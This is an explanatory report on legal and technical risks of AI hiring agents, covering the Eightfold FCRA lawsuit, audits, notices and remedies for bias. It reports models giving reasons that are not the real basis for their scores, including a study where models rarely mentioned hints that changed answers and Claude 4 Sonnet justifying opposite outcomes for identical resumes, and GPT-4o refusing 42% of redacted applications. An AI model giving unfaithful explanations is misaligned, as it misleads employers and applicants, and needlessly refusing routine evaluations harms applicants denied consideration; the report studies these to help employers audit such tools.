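The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 already gives American applicants a chance to see and dispute a background report before an employer rejects them because of it. In January 2026, two applicants sued the hiring-software vendor Eightfold AI, arguing that its scores count as background reports under the Act.

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in their address. She was not interviewed for either. Sruti Bhaumik has more than ten years' experience in project management. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) names only Eightfold as a defendant, not PayPal or any other employer.

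The dispute is about Eightfold's "Match Score", which rates an applicant's fit for a job from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. According to the complaint, a language model first compares the resume with the job description. The software then calculates features such as overlapping skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and the applicant's similarity to people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into a prediction.

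The FCRA defines a consumer report broadly. It includes any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" and that an employer is expected to use in deciding whether to hire them. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to supply such reports to others. If Eightfold is one, these duties follow:

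1. Before getting the score, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document and obtain written authorisation. It must also certify to the vendor that it has done so and will follow the later steps.
2. Before rejecting anyone because of the score, the employer must send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights.
3. The employer must then wait. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes this as "a reasonable period of time".
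4. If it still rejects the applicant, it must send a second notice saying so.

The vendor would also need reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and would have to investigate any information an applicant disputed. It would have to show applicants their files on request, although the act lets agencies omit "risk scores or predictors". The copy of the report that the employer provides might therefore be an applicant's only chance to see the score.

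Before rejecting an applicant based on a consumer report, an employer must send them a copy, so a hiring agent that uses these reports and rejects people immediately could not comply. Derek Mobley's rejection within an hour of applying would have been unlawful if it had been based on a consumer report and nobody had sent him a copy first.

Eightfold answers that it is a software company. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use. It also denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

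The most important question is probably where the data came from. The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say describes taking professional data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub. But they allege only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected such data about Kistler, along with her location and internet activity. Their complaint is that they have never seen their reports, which also leaves them without direct evidence of what the reports contained.

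The law firm ZwillGen sets out the arguments on both sides in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). If the score draws mostly on the employer's data, or the software works as part of the employer's own system, a court could treat it as an internal tool. But courts have long accepted that reports containing opinions can be consumer reports, and a score isn't exempt from the act just because an algorithm calculated it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance saying that scores built with data from outside the employer could be covered. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, as Built In reports, so the plaintiffs must now rely mainly on the statute.

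By the same reasoning, a vendor whose hiring agent searches the web for each applicant faces more legal risk than one whose agent reads only the application. An employer that builds and runs its own agent faces little risk under this theory, because no outside company supplies a report.

An applicant doesn't have to show discrimination, or even that the score was wrong. Damages for wilful violations are $100 to $1,000 each. A vendor that wilfully committed one violation against each of 100,000 applicants would owe between $10 million and $100 million, before any punitive damages. The plaintiffs also sue under a California law that allows at least $10,000 per person.

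The case moved to federal court in northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April and filed its reply brief in July. The court appears not to have ruled on that request by early December. Until it does, the simplest precaution for an employer is to find out whether its vendor uses any information that didn't come from the applicant or the employer.

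### Why the model's own explanation is unreliable

All these duties require somebody to know why the applicant was rejected. If an employer asks the language model why it gave a resume 44 out of 100, the model generates new text that plausibly connects the resume to the score, without looking up the calculation that produced the score.

A model's stated reason for a hiring decision may not be the real one. In Castleman and colleagues' test, for example, some models cited "better formatting". Karvonen and Marks measured racial and gender bias in models but found no trace of it in the models' written reasoning.

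Having the model write its reasons before the score doesn't ensure that those reasons include what decided the score. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by the model provider Anthropic, added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old and the questions were not about hiring, so the percentages don't carry over to a current hiring agent.

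An employer can test its agent's explanations by telling the model that it gave a resume 85 when it really gave 44, then asking it to explain the score. If the explanation of the false score is as fluent as the explanation of the real one, the employer shouldn't put the model's explanations in rejection letters.

### What to record instead

A better method is to limit what the model decides. The employer fixes the criteria and their weights before the job opens, and the model scores each criterion separately, quoting the passage it relied on. Ordinary software then adds up the scores and applies the pass mark. The criterion scores may still be biased, so they need a paired audit, but the employer at least knows that the total came from those scores. The method fails if one criterion is "overall fit", because the total then includes an unexplained judgement again.

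Suppose Paul Dombrowski applies to be a warehouse shift supervisor in Denver. The pass mark is 60, and the agent gives him 44.

| Criterion | Maximum | His score | Total if he had full marks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience supervising a shift | 40 | 26 | 58 |
| Stock-control software | 30 | 18 | 56 |
| Current forklift certificate | 30 | 0 | 74 |

The certificate is the only criterion on which full marks would have got him through. To confirm this, the employer changes only that fact on the resume and reruns the application several times, because scores vary. If he passes in 19 of 20 runs with a current certificate and in none without it, the employer has good evidence that the certificate was the reason for his rejection.

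Such a test can mislead when either of two problems would have been enough to reject someone. Correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so the employer has to test them together. Fixed criteria also prevent the agent from giving credit for an unusual strength that nobody thought to list. That drawback seems acceptable in a process that rejects people without human review, because fixed criteria make it possible to know why someone was rejected.

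### Two versions of the same notice

A typical rejection email to Dombrowski would fail:

> Thank you for applying to be a warehouse shift supervisor. Our team reviewed your application carefully but is proceeding with candidates whose leadership experience is a closer match. We will keep your details on file.

Nobody on the team reviewed the application, and leadership experience wasn't the reason for the rejection. The rejection email also doesn't mention the software or the applicant's rights. Giving a false reason could hurt the employer in a discrimination case, because the Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that a jury may infer discrimination partly from its disbelief of the employer's explanation.

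This version would serve him better:

> On 3 February we rejected your application for warehouse shift supervisor. Software made this decision using only your resume and application form, and no person reviewed it. You scored 44 out of 100, below the pass mark of 60, mainly because you received 0 out of 30 points for a current forklift certificate. Your resume lists "forklift certified, 2021", and the software treated the certificate as expired because operators need a new evaluation every three years. With a current certificate you would have scored 74 and received an interview. If you have renewed it, you can send us the date and we will score your application again. You can also ask to see the data we used, correct any errors in it, or have a person reconsider the decision. You can find instructions for each at the link below or write to the hiring office at this address.

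If Dombrowski renewed his certificate in 2025 and forgot to update his resume, he can now fix the mistake with one email. An employer worried that such detail will teach applicants what to claim can ask to see the certificate, which it should do for a forklift operator anyway.

### How long to keep the records

Federal rules under Title VII and the ADA require employers to keep applications and related hiring records for one year from the date of the record or the decision, whichever is later. If an applicant files a charge with the EEOC, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. The ADEA's rules also require employers to keep applications for one year.

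Colorado requires employers to keep records for three years from the decision. *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, says these records may include the tool's version identifiers and change logs. California's civil rights regulations require four years and expressly cover data from automated decision tools. An employer hiring nationally would find it simplest to keep everything for four years. If *Kistler* succeeds, four years may be too short, because applicants can bring some FCRA claims up to five years after a violation.

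In Europe the employer also needs a deletion date, because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The employer can keep what it needs to defend a possible claim, but saying "we will keep your details on file" is not enough, because it sets no time limit.

An employer can't count on being able to rerun an application later, even if it saves the records, because model providers retire old models, often within a couple of years. Testing the replacement model wouldn't show why the old one rejected someone. The employer should therefore run the one-fact tests when it sends the notice and store the results with the application.

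## What to do when an audit finds a disparity

An employer whose audit finds a disparity should confirm the finding, identify the hiring stage that produces it, and check whether the criterion responsible predicts job performance. It should then look for an alternative that produces less disparity, decide whether to change, suspend or keep the practice, and record its reasons. Adjusting the results to remove the disparity without taking these steps can itself be unlawful.

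### From the finding to a decision

In the outcome audit's example, the resume screen passed 40% of group A's 1,200 applicants and 35% of group B's 800. That gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the employer should repeat only this comparison on new applications. If the finding came from a paired audit, the employer should also rule out a fault in the test, such as the ban on ties that produced Chen and Xiao's ratio of 0.39. During these checks, the employer can delay sending that stage's rejections for a few weeks, since a rejection is easy to reverse before the applicant receives it.

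Suppose the disparity is confirmed, and the logs show that most of it comes from points the hiring agent deducts for career gaps. The employer now needs to know whether the score predicts performance ratings better with the deduction than without it, but few employers have enough hires to tell. If a score's true correlation with later performance were 0.25, a study of 60 hires would detect it only about half the time, and the employer would need about 125 hires for an 80% chance of detecting it. The employer can't use content validity to justify the deduction instead, because a career gap is not a sample of the work.

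The Uniform Guidelines also make such a study laborious. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation and argues that employers should not have to do the study. Unless courts agree, an employer that can't show that the deduction predicts anything will struggle to defend it.

The employer looks for an alternative by rerunning the 2,000 stored applications without the deduction. Suppose 516 people from group A and 332 from group B now pass, 88 more in total than before. If the employer can't interview that many, it can raise the pass mark for everyone until 760 pass again, say 462 from group A and 298 from group B. The pass rates are then 38.5% and 37.25%, a ratio of 0.97.

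The new screen must also still pick good candidates. The employer can test this with pairs in which one candidate has one more required qualification than the other. If the screen fails to prefer the better-qualified candidate, Castleman and colleagues count that as "over-assessment" of the other. These failures should not become more common after the change, and they should be equally common whichever group the better-qualified candidate belongs to.

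If the alternative works as well, the employer should adopt it. If nobody can explain or justify the gap, the employer should suspend the screen and have people read the applications. It should keep the practice only if it has evidence that the practice predicts performance and that the alternatives do worse. The written reasons should list the alternatives tried, their results, who made the decision and when that person will review it. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which reads disparate impact very narrowly, accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of intentional discrimination, so an employer that finds such an alternative and ignores it risks liability even under that narrow reading.

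### Telling the model not to discriminate

Adding an anti-bias instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it also works under realistic conditions. They took 111 real IT resumes, added names and pronouns suggesting Black or White and male or female candidates, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness.

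When the prompt included little other context, the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company name, job locations and the culture description from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

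Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference, so that language did not cause the bias. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced bias. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

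Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed any of this. Claude 4 Sonnet evaluated the same resume under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It described Williams's government and military IT experience as transferable and recommended an interview, but cited the same background as a reason to reject Baker.

These models are now one to two years old, all the resumes came from one field, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. But a 2026 experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues had a similar result. They told five models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer one from the other. Women's average advantage fell from 0.162 points to 0.137 on a ten-point scale, a change that chance could explain. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women was statistically significant only with the instruction. They tested only one wording,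 so a better one may exist.

Asking a model for reasons is no more dependable. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from the GPT-4 era and found that neither this nor appealing to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An employer can reasonably include a neutral instruction, since it is easy to add, but shouldn't rely on it until a paired audit with the full prompt shows that it works. The appeal to diversity is best left out, because a rejected White or male applicant could cite it as evidence of a preference.

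### Removing identifying details

Removing names had a much larger effect in the Japanese experiment, but only because it made the male and female versions identical. These identical pairs still received different scores 17% of the time, purely from random variation.

When the redaction filter replaced each name with a placeholder marking a private person, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications. A hiring agent that treats a missing score as a zero would have rejected all of these unscored applications. Replacing names with applicant numbers might work better, but the employer would have to test it.

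Other clues survive redaction, as the paired audits showed, and models can act on them. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised resumes listing membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 versions of 100 resumes that differed in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking them for explanations sometimes seemed to make the bias worse.

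Deleting the activities section would remove more clues, along with some evidence of what a person can do. The employer would have to delete it for everyone, because Chen and Xiao's models tended to prefer resumes that included the section. Redaction can't hide an applicant's voice in an interview, although the agent can score a transcript instead. It also doesn't help with the career-gap deduction, which harms group B even when the agent can't identify its members.

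### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy works inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as the model's "direction" for race. They found one for sex in the same way. As the model reads an application, the method moves its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two averages:

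$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* the direction, *b* the midpoint and *v′* the result. The edit is the same for every applicant, and afterwards their activations no longer differ along that direction.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. It also worked on the university clues, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios. The drawbacks varied by model. The table shows the change in score on a general-knowledge test, and the share of candidates accepted when the prompt included company details.

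| Model | Change in test score (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Raising one group's rate to close even a 15-point gap would add only 7.5 points to the average. The edit evidently changed something else about how the model judges candidates, so an employer would have to check the model's accuracy and pass mark again.

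This is the most effective remedy in the published experiments for bias that a model picked up in training, but few employers can use it because it requires access to the model's internals. That rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini unless the provider does the work. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for Black and White candidates and for men and women, so employers can't yet rely on it to correct age or disability bias.

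### Changing the criteria or the model

Changing a criterion is the only one of these remedies that addresses a neutral rule, and the employer can test the change on its stored applications before adopting it.

Switching models is quick, but the effects are hard to predict. In Gao and colleagues' audit, replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cut the gap in favour of women from 5.8 percentage points to 0.4. It would also have introduced a gap of 0.7 points in favour of Black-coded names, where the older model showed no clear one. The newer model accepted 46% of applicants, up from 25%, so the employer would have had nearly twice as many people to interview. An employer should run several candidate models on the same applications and compare results for every group, not just those in the original disparity.

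### Ricci and the ban on adjusting scores

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited how an employer may respond to a disparity. About 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed New Haven's exam for fire lieutenants, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had done well on the exam sued and won 5–4.

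The Court held that discarding results because of race is disparate treatment, unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The city needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, so a low ratio is not enough. A federal appeals court has since applied the same reasoning to sex. But the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

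Dropping the career-gap deduction for next year's applicants is a design choice of that kind. Discarding this year's shortlist because it contains too few people from group B is what New Haven did. Rescoring this year's applicants falls between the two. The employer could argue that nobody had spent months preparing for a resume screen and that its own study found no link between career gaps and performance, but it should have that study before rescoring anyone.

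An employer that intervenes has a stronger legal position when a paired audit shows that the agent scores applicants lower for having Black names, because the employer is then stopping disparate treatment rather than discarding a valid result.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 separately bans adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end the practice of ranking job seekers only against others of their own race on a federal aptitude test. It is not settled whether a language model's resume score is such a test, but an employer would be wise to assume it is. That rules out adding three points to every woman's score or telling the agent to shortlist equal numbers from each group.

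### The federal position on race-conscious measures

The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci* and considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that could cover an employer's search for a less discriminatory alternative, even though Title VII gives employers a reason to look for one. The office also says racial diversity can never count as a business necessity.

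On 30 June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans. According to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*, the agency concluded that the guidance was inconsistent with Title VII. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 that allow some such plans still stand, though the agency suggests that later cases have weakened them.

The Justice Department overstated employers' protection when it announced that they can use tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because groups' results differ. Its opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green points out, and applicants can still sue. Former agency leaders call the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

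An employer facing these two positions should make changes that apply to everyone and that it can justify as job-related. "The deduction did not predict performance" is a much safer written reason than "we needed a ratio above 0.8", provided it is true. Few should object to removing names, since the office lists blind auditions among the practices it presumes to be job-related.

### People already rejected

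Without the deduction, 88 rejected applicants in the example would have passed the screen, 36 from group A and 52 from group B. The employer should invite all 88 to interview for the next vacancies and let the people already hired keep their jobs. Inviting only the 52 from group B would be a preference by group. At the agent's usual rates, about eight of the 88 would have received offers, which is a rough estimate of how many have a serious claim.

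Rescoring doesn't help if the fault lay in the evidence itself. Someone whose accent the voice interviewer misheard needs a new interview.

No general federal rule requires the employer to tell these people what happened, and an invitation may prompt some of them to see a lawyer. Rejected applicants normally have 180 days from the rejection to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency. An applicant who wins a Title VII disparate-impact claim can receive back pay or a job, but not compensatory or punitive damages. Under *Ford Motor Co. v. EEOC* (1982), back pay generally stops accruing once the employer unconditionally offers the job it had refused, so contacting people early can reduce what the employer owes as well as the harm to them.

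### The evidence an audit creates

A plaintiff can use a bad audit result against the employer, so some employers will be tempted to skip the audit, or to have a lawyer commission it in the hope of keeping the result secret.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), so a plaintiff's expert can obtain the application records and calculate the same pass rates. Copying in a lawyer doesn't make routine monitoring privileged. New York requires employers to publish a summary of the audit. An employer that relies on its testing as a defence will usually have to disclose related documents, including the bad results.

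Not testing is also risky, because California lets courts consider the absence of testing and the harm continues in the meantime. If the example's hiring agent ran unexamined for three years, it would have wrongly screened out about 264 people instead of 88. The most sensible arrangement is a routine audit that the employer expects to disclose, with separate, confidential legal advice on what to do about the results. An employer that isn't prepared to act on an audit should stop using the hiring agent.

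### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Paired audit, and last year's applications through both versions |
| New prompt or company description | Paired audit with the complete new prompt |
| New threshold | Selection rates for each group, from stored scores |
| New job family | Validation, and a paired audit with resumes for those jobs |
| New vendor | Everything, including speech recognition and pay |
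| Any remedy | The original comparison on fresh data, the other groups, and accuracy |

The employer should run these tests before the change takes effect, and check real outcomes once enough people have applied. Prompt changes are the easiest to miss because a recruiter can make one in a minute without telling anyone.
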